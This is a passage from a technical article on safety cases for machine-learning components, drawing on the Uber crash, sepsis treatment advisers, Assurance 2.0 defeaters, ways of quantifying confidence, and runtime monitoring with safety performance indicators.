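| The software can predict the path of anyone crossing the road. | It discarded an object's history after each change of label and did not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. |
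| Waiting a second before hard braking makes the car safer overall. | In a real emergency the car needed the operator to act during that second, but gave no alarm. |
| The car is safe without Volvo's emergency braking. | Uber's software braked less hard and would not brake hard just to reduce an impact. |
| One operator will notice a hazard and respond in time. | Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. |
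| Uber will find out if operators stop watching. | Managers usually checked videos only after somebody reported a problem. |

Much depended on one person, the operator, who was in effect the car's runtime monitor. If a hazard had appeared at a random moment on that trip, there was about a one in three chance that the operator would have been looking down. Kroll and colleagues report that prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and they borrow the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails.

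### What "a human will check" has to mean

Many safety cases for learned components include a claim that a person will catch the component's mistakes. That person needs four things, and a case should have evidence for each:

| Condition | What the case must show | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The person can notice a mistake and act before it does harm. | Timed trials with unexpected failures |
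| Information | The person can tell that an output is wrong. | Trials with some wrong outputs, using only the information available in practice |
| Attention | The person still checks after months of correct outputs. | Observations during long periods of ordinary use |
| Authority | The person can overrule the component without suffering for it. | Records of past overrules and what happened afterwards |

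Supervisors' attention is an especially difficult problem because it tends to fall as the component improves. The NTSB cites evidence from several fields that people who watch a reliable machine become complacent. Developers therefore cannot assume, from measurements made with an early, unreliable version, that people will supervise a better one equally well.

A sepsis treatment adviser called the AI Clinician shows how hard it is to establish that doctors can check a component. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), it learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients, divided into four-hour blocks. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*,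 applied AMLAS to it. They defined four hazardous decisions and counted how often doctors had made them in the records:

| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which doctors made this decision |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no treatment for low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluids despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 54% |
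| The maximum dose of fluids despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

The researchers then retrained the adviser with a penalty for each of these decisions. Doctors had made one of them at 2.2% of the points in the records. The original adviser recommended one at 2.0% of the points and the retrained version at 1.9%, which still amounts to 18,929 hazardous recommendations. The team did not test the adviser in a hospital or study how doctors would use it, so the safety case still needs evidence that doctors would reject the bad advice.

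Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, looked for such evidence in a simulated ward. Each of 38 intensive care doctors treated six simulated patients and saw advice that the researchers had made up, including two unsafe recommendations. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, or 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion are counted. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones.

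If doctors behaved the same way with the retrained AI Clinician, then of about 19 hazardous recommendations in every 1,000, they would stop 16 and miss three. They would also stop about 280 safe recommendations. A cautious safety case should assume that doctors stop only 75% of hazardous recommendations, the lower end of the study's 95% confidence interval, in which case they would miss about five.

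Even that may be too optimistic, because the simulation had no time pressure and its unsafe doses were extreme. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so the doctors had more reason to stay alert than they would with an adviser that is usually right. In the hospital records, doctors also gave little or no treatment in more than half of the cases of low blood pressure, and a doctor who would have made that decision anyway is unlikely to reject the same recommendation from an adviser. Some of those decisions may have been right, for example for dying patients, but then the adviser's hazard count is wrong too.

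Explanations did not clearly help. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors showed that they looked at the adviser's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more often at the explanations or the patient's chart. A safety case therefore cannot treat an explanation as evidence that a doctor will use it to find a mistake.

A larger experiment measured the quality of the final decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 doctors written descriptions of complex cases, with advice in one of three forms from a different sepsis adviser. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment.

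| Advice | Doctors' decisions that were optimal | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did much better than the adviser alone, often by changing a poor recommendation into a similar but better treatment. Evidence about people can therefore strengthen a safety case as well as weaken it. But none of the three forms of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice, so the experiment does not show that the adviser helps. The doctors also copied a single recommendation more often than they would have agreed with it by chance, and about as much when it was poor as when it was good.

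The average result for the component was misleading here too. Sivaraman and colleagues estimated from the records of 6,928 past patients that the adviser's recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions. But that advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, which are the cases where doctors most need help.

### Joining the arguments together

A safety case for a sepsis adviser has to connect the model's results with the doctors' behaviour and with the effects on patients. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a structure for this. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded: the argument weighs safety against other values, connects technical and social claims, and builds on established safety practice. For a component with one specific purpose, it has three levels, each with its own method from the University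 of York:

| Level | Method | Example for the sepsis adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | PRAISE (Principles-based Ethics Assurance) | The patients who bear the risk of wrong doses also share in the benefit. |
| Whole system | SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) | Doctors stop hazardous advice in time. |
| Component | AMLAS | The model rarely recommends a hazardous dose. |

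PRAISE takes four principles from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. Its top claim is that benefit, remaining risk and limits on autonomy are "equitable across all affected stakeholders". To support it, developers must show that the system brings real benefits without unjustified harm, and does not entrench existing inequalities. They must also justify any trade-offs and rule out unacceptable combinations of roles, such as bearing risk without getting any benefit. Uber would have found it hard to meet that last requirement for its tests in Tempe, because pedestrians bore some of the risk, while any benefit to them lay in the future and depended on the technology's success.

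A system could lower the total number of deaths while moving some of the risk onto people who never agreed to it. A fairness score and an average accident rate both leave this out. An ordinary safety case might accept the lower total, but under PRAISE the developers would have to justify the shift.

Linking the levels also helps developers trace a danger to something they can change. In another study of sepsis treatment that Habli and colleagues describe, the hazard was a sudden large change in the vasopressor dose. The original model recommended such a change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors. The developers added a penalty for these changes and gave the model information about the previous dose, which cut the rate to 8%. Because that is still well above the doctors' rate, the argument about the whole system would have to cover how the ward deals with the remaining large changes.

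Information can also pass from the ward to the developers. Hospital rules may require a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency a doctor sometimes tells the nurse to go ahead and writes the prescription later. Software that requires an electronic prescription first would follow the rules but delay urgent treatment. Developers can find such problems only by studying how people work in practice.

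A case this broad could become unmanageable. SMIRK already needed 34 items of evidence for a single component. Adding ethics, staffing and management could produce a case that nobody reads in full, and Kroll and colleagues warn that a large amount of irrelevant paperwork can be worse than none. Habli and colleagues accept that safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise. They also admit that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into specific requirements, and they call for more case studies of real systems.

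Their structure partly answers this. Each argument is a separate module, so specialists can write and review their own part, and the amount of detail depends on how critical, new and uncertain the system is. A tool that sorts appointment letters would need far less detail than one that recommends drug doses. But dividing the case into modules does not remove hazards that arise between them. In Tempe, the braking design assumed an attentive operator, but the staffing arrangements did not provide one. Separate teams could have written a plausible module on each without noticing the conflict.

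Somebody has to compare what each module assumes with what the others deliver. For a low-risk tool, a single page could list every assumption about people, the evidence for it and who is responsible for it. The system depends on these assumptions even if the case omits them.

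## How much confidence does the argument deserve?

A safety case can conclude that little risk remains and still be wrong, because its argument may rest on a false assumption about the staff, the data or the statistics. Confidence is how strongly a reader should believe that the argument is right. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this with weather forecasting. If a forecaster's predictions of sun have been wrong one time in 20, a new prediction of sun deserves 95% confidence, which is a measure of how reliable the forecaster's method is.

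Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that joins the two:

overall risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong)

*P* is the probability that the argument is right. Suppose a safety case concludes that a car misses one stop sign in 1,000, assuming the detector's misses rarely fall on the same signs. If that assumption is false, the car misses one in 20.

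| Miss rate if the argument is right | Confidence in the argument | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | About 1 in 290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | About 1 in 390 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | About 1 in 670 |

Raising confidence in the argument from 95% to 99% reduces risk more than lowering the claimed miss rate tenfold, because most of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

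### Reasons to doubt

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. In Adelard's templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the conclusion without showing that it is false.

| Target | Example for the sign detector | Kind |
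|---|---|---|
| The claim | On a trial drive, the detector never found four of the 40 stop signs. | Rebutting |
| The evidence | Some of the labels in the test data are wrong. | Undercutting |
| The step from evidence to claim | The test images came from the cities used for training. | Undercutting |

To find defeaters, a team can ask whether the case leaves out hazards, whether its authors were biased, and whether the tests covered enough conditions. It can also write a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe, and judge how strong it is. Barrett and colleagues want some critics to come from outside the company. Outsiders may criticize more sincerely than the appointed devil's advocates Kroll and colleagues describe.

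### Working through one doubt

Suppose the developers claim that the detector finds stop signs in at least 95% of frames on streets in British towns and cities. In their test it found signs in 96.5% of frames, but the training and test images all came from London, Leeds and Bristol.

The same signs may appear in both the training and test data, so the detector may have learned to recognise their surroundings. The developers can check this from the location of each image. Suppose they remove every test sign that also appears in the training data, and the result falls to 95.8%, which is still above the limit. Streets elsewhere may also look different, which the developers can check only with new images. They therefore collect images from six more places, chosen at random. The detector meets the limit in five, but finds signs in only 88% of frames in the sixth, a hilly town where the camera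 often sees signs from below.

The claim is now false as written, and the developers have two ways to repair the case:

- **Add evidence.** They can train the detector on images from hilly places and test it again. The new test needs different towns, because the developers have now used the sixth to improve the model.
- **Narrow the claim.** They can limit it to the eight places where the detector met the limit. The car must then refuse to drive itself anywhere else, so the case needs a further claim that the car always knows where it is.

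Even if all six places had passed, the original claim would have had weak support. The doubt is about places, so the sample size is six, however many images the developers took in each. Six passes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the detector would fail in fewer than about 39% of British towns and cities. Lowering that figure to 5% would take 59 passes in a row, so narrowing the claim is much less work.

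### Defeater Cards

The developers should keep a record of this doubt after answering it, because it will arise again whenever they retrain the model. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that engineers record such doubts, called defeaters, inconsistently and often too vaguely to be useful, with several published examples amounting to "Unless it doesn't work."

Their remedy is a standard form with six questions: what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when it arises, where in the system it applies, and how the team will deal with it. The last answer includes the limits of the team's response and any remaining risk. To design the form, the researchers reviewed 46 papers. Two researchers independently labelled the themes in these papers and settled their differences, and the team turned the themes into 16 criteria for good records.

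They then tried the form on a small drone and on a circuit made of DNA. The drone combines radar, optical sensors and radio signals from other aircraft. When these disagree, it can switch between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it, which happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The remedy on the drone's card is to stop the optical sensor from pointing too near the Sun. This might help with glare, but not with the other causes listed, radar clutter and partly hidden objects. A reviewer can notice the mismatch because the causes and the remedy are on the same page.

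The two examples show that people can fill in the form, but not that it helps reviewers find more faults. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies to future work. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many trivial doubts and leaves out serious ones to make its case look robust. The number of answered defeaters is therefore a poor measure of confidence.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI have made defeaters central to a stricter way of writing safety cases. They introduced this method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and explained how to judge the resulting cases in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024).

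Every step in the argument should be deductive, meaning that the lower claims together guarantee the claim above them. The conveyor argument would fail this test because it is missing a goal. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if the lower claims only suggest the conclusion, something is missing, and the gap may hide a danger. The author has to fill the gap, often with a side-claim that states the conditions under which the step works. For an argument that deals with hazards one by one, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete and that the argument also covers hazards that occur together.

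Evidence enters in two steps. The author first states what somebody measured, such as "the detector found signs in 96.5% of test frames". A second step leads from there to something useful, such as "the detector will find signs in 95% of frames on the road". The doubt about the three cities concerns this second step. One way to judge such evidence is a measure from the statistician I. J. Good:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)]

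Suppose a detector that works everywhere would pass the three-city test 95% of the time, and one that works only in those cities would pass it 90% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06 and its logarithm is close to zero, so a pass is almost no evidence that a detector works in other cities. If the second detector would pass a test in new cities only 30% of the time, the ratio for that test is about 3.

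Authors must also look for evidence against their own claims. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how counterclaims and counter-cases can reduce confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what supports one's view. The search can stop when the argument is "indefeasible", meaning the authors are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. Some doubts will remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby sort them by risk. The authors must remove or reduce any doubt that is significant on its own. They may accept minor doubts if the total stays manageable. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable, but not 100. They can ignore doubts that would be negligible even in large numbers.

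Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires a nearly complete understanding of how a system works. Their 2024 paper deals mainly with conventional systems, and this standard is hard to meet for a learned component because nobody understands a large neural network that well. An author can still make the step from test results to safety on the road deductive by adding the side-claim that the test images represent conditions on the road. But that side-claim is as doubtful as the original step, so adding it makes the doubt easier to see but doesn't reduce it.

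### A case for a self-driving car

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, a driving system from the British company Wayve. One neural network does all the driving, so there is no separate sign detector to examine.

Researchers from the University of Warwick and Wayve want to make sure the safety case leaves nothing out. They divide the work into requirements, testing and operation, and then into 15 stages. For each stage they consider five factors: people, tools, methods, materials and the organisation around them. Each factor needs one argument that it is suitable and another that somebody has checked this, which makes at least 150 smaller cases.

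The paper presents three parts of the argument, covering the requirement documents, the test staff and the procedures after release. The evidence for the staff consists of their CVs and of reports confirming their qualifications. This is relevant, but a team could fill all 150 places with such documents and still not know how often the car drives past a stop sign. A grid of stages and factors also does not guarantee a complete list of hazards. The published tables contain no defeaters, although defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0. The row on the people who run the tests repeats the claim about those who set up the test equipment, a copying error that is easy to make when every part looks alike. Chen and colleagues call their qualitative checks insufficient for complex evidence and plan to look for numerical ones.

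### Confidence as a number

The obvious way to calculate confidence is to give each claim a probability and combine them. Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and a reviewer has 95% confidence in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the claims may be dependent, the reviewer can only guarantee a probability of at least 50%, because the ten 5% doubts could add up to 50%.

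Either rule makes high confidence hard to reach for a large argument. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. To reach 95% confidence overall, they needed 99.3% confidence in every part, which they think would be very hard to justify.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these two rules but no longer do for general use, because the result is always low for a large argument and depends little on how the claims support one another. In their 2025 report, they choose the rule according to how the claims support one another. The table applies the report's rules to three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

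| Relationship between the three claims | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they are related. | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent. | 61% |
| All must be true, and each depends on those before it. | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk (50%, 30% and 20% of it). | 86.5% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but they may share the same blind spots. | At least 90% |
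| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their weaknesses are independent. | 99.7% |

(The third row assumes 89% confidence in the second claim if the first is true, and 95% in the third if both are.)

The choice of row is a judgement, and it matters far more than a change of a few points in any of the three figures. A team might treat road tests and simulator tests as independent support for a detector, but if the same people chose the scenes for both, they may have overlooked the same dangers in both.

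### Bayesian networks and belief functions

A Bayesian network can represent such connections directly. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that passes its tests. The result depends on both the program and the reference used to judge its outputs. For a learned component, that reference is the labels. In their example, an incorrect program still passes 33% of the time, mainly because the reference is poor. If the team first confirms that the specification is easy to test against, that figure falls to 13%.

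The network gives 99.5% confidence in a program that passes the test, but the assumed starting figures already imply 98.5% before any test, so the test adds only one percentage point. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they "plucked" the figures "from the air", and they value the exercise mainly because it makes people think about how the claims depend on each other.

Belief functions, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, let a reviewer leave some belief unassigned. For example, a reviewer might put 60% on a claim being true, 10% on it being false and 30% on "don't know". The belief in the claim is 60%, and its plausibility, the most belief the evidence allows, is 90%. A single probability would not distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence.

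The difficulty is in combining opinions. A well-known example from the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh can be adapted to a faulty car. One expert is 99% sure that the camera is to blame, another is 99% sure that the map is, and each gives the software the remaining 1%. The theory's original rule discards everything they disagree on and so assigns 100% to the software, which both thought very unlikely to be at fault. Researchers have proposed many other rules without settling on one.

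### Methods that give implausible results

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such methods for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related theories, and one used weighted averages. Most of their inventors had offered only a worked example as evidence, with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example and then changed it to see whether the answer stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the methods.

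In one example, a system is safe if its designers have dealt with every hazard on a list. The reviewer's confidence that the list is complete should therefore matter a great deal. Under a method based on Bayesian networks, it hardly matters at all:

| Confidence that the list is complete | Result of the method | Result under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
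| 0.01% | 86.4% | 0.009% |

Averaging has a different weakness, which is that an author can raise the result by splitting up a strong claim. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the strong claim into ten smaller ones, each also at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because smaller pieces of evidence would normally deserve less confidence. They add that their method calculates confidence only after reviewers have accepted every claim as true, so a very weak claim would already have stopped the process. That is a reasonable defence, but it relies on the reviewers rather than the calculation to catch weak claims.

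Their own rule can also mislead. In one of their examples, tests give 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined figure is 99.5%. The reviewer has only 90% confidence that they are independent, so the rule multiplies the figures and gives just under 90%. A second piece of favourable evidence has apparently lowered confidence from 95%. But if the two are not independent, the tests still justify 95% by themselves. Counting both possibilities gives at least 99%:

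0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95% ≈ 99%

The lower figure is cautious, but a team that relied on it might decide to drop the analysis.

### Should a safety case give a number?

Supporters of expressing confidence in numbers point out that words are vague too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, when people interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently. Numbers can also show where more evidence would help most, and how much checking developers can safely skip for a less dangerous system. Barrett and colleagues use both the numbers and the effort each defeater would take to decide which defeaters to tackle first.

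Critics reply that a precise figure can hide a weak judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this happened with Challenger, where managers relied on numerical estimates while engineers worried about the seals. Graydon and Holloway fear that apparent rigour will lead people to trust nonsense. They want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone uses these methods to help decide whether a critical system may enter service. Surveys and interviews have found little enthusiasm for them among the people who review safety cases.

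The two sides are closer than they seem. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby themselves deny that a single measurement can capture confidence, and their later report uses numbers only to supplement logic and the search for defeaters. The evidence supports that limited role. A reviewer can learn from changing an assumption and seeing how much the result changes, but no method has a track record of accuracy that would justify a pass mark of, say, 95%. Developers could start to build one with small claims, such as that a detector will pass in a new city. They could record their confidence in each claim before running the test, then check whether claims held at 95% prove true about 95% of the time.

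### Language models as writers and reviewers

Barrett and colleagues use language models in place of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities in a safety case. They adapt the Delphi method, in which experts usually give separate estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The researchers argue that others can repeat this process and inspect its reasoning more easily than they could with a human panel. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

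Other researchers have used language models to search for defeaters or to review whole arguments. Gohar and colleagues cite several of these studies but give no error rates. They warn that biases from training can affect the results, and recommend recording on each card which tool produced the doubt.

The error rates that matter are the share of real weaknesses a model misses and the share of its suggestions that are baseless. If a safety case has 40 real weaknesses and a model finds 30 of them along with 90 false ones, reviewers must read 120 suggestions to find the 30, and ten weaknesses remain. That could still be worthwhile if the reviewers would have missed most of the 30 on their own. A team can estimate both rates by planting known faults in an old safety case and checking what the model reports.

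A model's mistakes are more dangerous when it drafts the argument than when it proposes defeaters. A baseless defeater takes up some of a reviewer's time, but a false claim in a fluent draft may stay in the safety case if nobody notices it. Using the same model to write the argument and then look for its faults adds little protection, because the model may overlook the same things both times.

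## What keeps a safety case valid after deployment?

A safety case is written for the system, surroundings and users studied before release. Any of these can change later and make one of its claims false, even if the original argument was sound.

| What changes | Example | Claim that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | A country introduces a new design of stop sign. | The test images represent the signs on the road. |
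| Sensors | A garage fits a different camera. | The training images resemble those from the car. |
| Component | Retraining improves detection in fog but worsens it at dusk. | The test results describe the model in use. |
| Users | Nurses stop checking patients with low risk scores. | Staff catch the predictor's misses. |
| Known hazards | Staff discover a danger that nobody had listed. | The hazard analysis is complete. |

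In the last row only people's knowledge has changed, because the hazard analysis was incomplete from the start.

Paterson and colleagues recommend two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component against its safety requirements during use, so that the system can switch to a backup or a safer mode when the component fails to meet them. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes, in the surroundings or the organisation, that could make the requirements themselves unsuitable.

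### A correct result with an incomplete map

A prostate cancer tool in clinical use, Paige Prostate Suite, shows why hazard analysis has to continue after release. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examines its use in a British hospital. The tool classifies images of biopsy slides as suspicious or not. For each suspicious slide, it provides a tissue map that fogs out the areas it rates as harmless. A pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

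One hazard is that the tool correctly flags a slide but maps only part of the tumour. The software calculates the tumour's length from the map, so the tumour may look smaller than it is. Doctors use tumour size, among other things, to judge whether a patient can safely have surveillance. A test of classification alone would count this slide as a success.

In the original study, Jia and colleagues found this hazard by working through the hospital's procedures and asking how each output could be missing, late or wrong. They rated the risk as minor, did not link it to any harm to a patient, and described the entry as a "more refined" definition of a hazard from development. Paterson and colleagues instead present it as a hazard that emerged during deployment and led the team to revisit its hazard analysis.

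The same analysis covered the link to the hospital's computers. This hospital removes patients' identities before sending slides to the tool, then matches the results back to the patients. A mismatch could give one patient another's result, so the team added a control against it. The three hospital trusts in the study connect the tool in different ways, and a safety case for one does not fully cover the others. The University of Oxford (2026) has since announced the results of the wider study. The study's lead author, Clare Verrill, concluded that the health service could introduce the technology safely alongside expert pathologists.

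### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim, with a threshold that shows when the claim no longer holds. Aviation has long used such indicators, and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, applies them to safety cases. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) also includes exposure, the amount of use over which events are counted. For example, a team can't judge three missed road signs without knowing whether its cars passed 30 signs or 30,000.

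Lagging indicators count outcomes such as accidents, while leading indicators count earlier warnings, such as detections with low confidence.

Suppose a safety case claims that a fleet's cameras miss fewer than one stop sign in 200. Each car has a map of known signs and records a miss whenever it passes one that the camera never reported. The fleet passes 2,000 mapped signs a week, so a detector exactly at the limit would miss ten on average. Because the number varies by chance, the team needs two thresholds:

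| Misses in a week | Conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | The miss rate is below the limit, with 95% confidence. | Continue as before. |
| 5 to 15 | The miss rate could be on either side of the limit. | Examine each miss and add the next week's results. |
| 16 or more | The miss rate is above the limit, with 95% confidence. | Keep the cars off the affected roads, find the cause and revise the case. |

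If the true miss rate rose to one in 100, the count would reach 16 within a week about 84% of the time. These figures assume that misses are independent. If 16 cars miss the same overgrown sign, all 16 misses have one cause, so the team should also count how many different signs the cameras missed. When a camera misses a new sign that is not yet on the map, there is no record of the miss, so people would have to check a sample of the video to find such cases.

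Narrowing the operating conditions is often the quickest response. Waymo restricted freeway driving in 2026 because its cars could enter closed construction zones and continue at speed, according to a recall notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It also tightened its weather limits because its cars could drive into standing water on fast roads, according to another NHTSA recall notice. Neither problem had a permanent fix ready at the time.

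### Unfamiliar inputs and drift

A runtime monitor can check each input separately, as SMIRK's safety cage does when it rejects images unlike the training data. It can also check for drift, a gradual change across many inputs. For example, each foggy image may resemble the training data, but if fog becomes much more common than it was in the test data, the failure rate measured in testing no longer applies. A team can detect this by comparing the mix of recent inputs with the mix in the test data.

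Such a comparison misses changes in how the inputs relate to outcomes. If a hospital starts treating infections earlier, patients with the same blood results may become less likely to fall seriously ill. The records look the same as before, so the hospital can tell that the risk predictor is out of date only from patients' later outcomes.

Kläs and colleagues gave monitors for unfamiliar inputs no numerical credit, because nobody can collect a representative sample of such inputs. A monitor that catches 99% of snowy images may still miss most images of flooded roads.

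Other monitors check the component's outputs against explicit rules. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested one on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without warning, and the monitor caught 29 of them. In one case it caught, a nearby pedestrian vanished from the detector's output when the car turned into low sun.

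With only 31 failures, the monitor's true catch rate in such scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. In the two failures it missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule against this, but it compares the label with the object's true identity, which is available in a simulator but not in a car on the road.

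### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case links claims to measurements from operation, so the people responsible can revise the argument when the measurements change. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes an early version, which calculated confidence in chosen properties while a system was running. Denney and Pai go further by connecting the measurements to overall risk.

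One example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a controller keeps it near the centreline of the runway. If the aircraft strays too far, it may run off the side. Several barriers reduce this risk, including an emergency brake and a backup that takes over from the network. The safety target is at most one overrun in a million taxi operations.

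Counting overruns alone would give a slow and weak warning. A system three times as dangerous as the target would still have no more than one overrun in a million operations about 20% of the time. Denney and Pai therefore also set indicators for the barriers. The following figures are invented to show the advantage:

| | As approved | After a change in operation |
|---|---|---|
| The network loses the centreline | 1 in 1,000 operations | 1 in 1,000 operations |
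| The backup fails to take over | 1 in 100 times | 1 in 20 times |
| The emergency brake fails | 1 in 10 times | 1 in 10 times |
| **Backup failures** | 1 in 100,000 operations | 1 in 20,000 operations |
| **Overruns** | 1 in 1,000,000 operations | 1 in 200,000 operations |

If the failures are independent, the risk of an overrun has risen fivefold. Backup failures are ten times as common as overruns, so they reveal the change much sooner.

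Such a change could come from what Denney and Pai call "practical drift". An airport might let the network stay in control a little longer to clear the runway sooner. Nothing goes wrong, so staff accept the new practice and perhaps relax another barrier. The aircraft performs better and appears just as safe, but its safety margin has shrunk.

The paper's method for dividing the target needs care. If a tenth of taxi operations take place on a wet runway at dusk, the method allows one overrun in 100,000 of those operations. Every million operations include 100,000 of this kind, so they could use up the whole allowance of one overrun per million. The aircraft would then meet the overall target only if it never ran off the runway in any other conditions.

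### Updating belief in a claim

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) updates confidence in individual claims instead of the overall risk. Like belief functions, it divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For *r* observations that support the claim and *s* that count against it:

belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

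disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

During operation, the method collects results from an indicator over short windows. It adds the new observations to the old ones. If the window contains violations, it then moves part of the belief to disbelief as an extra penalty. The table applies this to a claim that starts with 36 observations in favour and two against, with the penalty taken as proportional to the disbelief from the new window.

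| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the window | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After ten frames with no violations | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| After ten frames with four violations, before the penalty | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| The same window, after the penalty | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The researchers added this penalty to the ordinary Bayesian update because a violation calls for a quick response, whereas a period without one is only weak evidence of safety.

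The method was tested in a simulator on a component that detects traffic cones around motorway construction sites. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. In one drive, the detector missed several cones, probably because some stood in front of others, and belief in the claim fell immediately and recovered slowly. Belief rose during a drive without violations. A short night drive left some uncertainty because it provided little evidence.

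In the case study, the calculation works as intended, but the indicator is a poor guide to safety. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, although the claim relies on a test in which the actual detector found about 96% of the cones. Frames with no cones count as successes, so driving on a road without cones raises confidence in cone detection. Calculating the indicator also requires the true number of cones, which is easy to get only in a simulator.

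The method also treats successive windows as independent. In the example above, 17 clean windows would restore belief from 0.56 to 0.90, which takes less than six seconds at 30 frames a second. The researchers acknowledge this assumption and plan to relax it. They also suggest that managers act only when a drop in confidence persists, so that the system doesn't switch back and forth. That would reduce false alarms, but because belief can recover so quickly, it could also hide a real problem.

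### What an update reopens

When monitoring reveals a fault, developers often retrain the component. The retrained model needs new evidence, even if its design and overall score are the same as the old one's. Two versions of a sign detector can each miss 5% of signs but miss different ones, so the team has to compare them sign by sign. Once the team has trained the model on images of past failures, it can no longer use those images as verification data.

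AMLAS requires its deployment checks again for every update, including evidence that a new software library does not affect the results. How much else the team must argue again depends on the change:

- **Retraining with new data** reopens the claims about data, learning, verification and deployment.
- **A new camera** also reopens the claim that the existing images are relevant.
- **A new country** can add hazards, so the team has to start again from the hazard analysis.
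- **A new decision component** can change the requirements for a detector that is itself unchanged, because SR1 depends on how the car combines detections.

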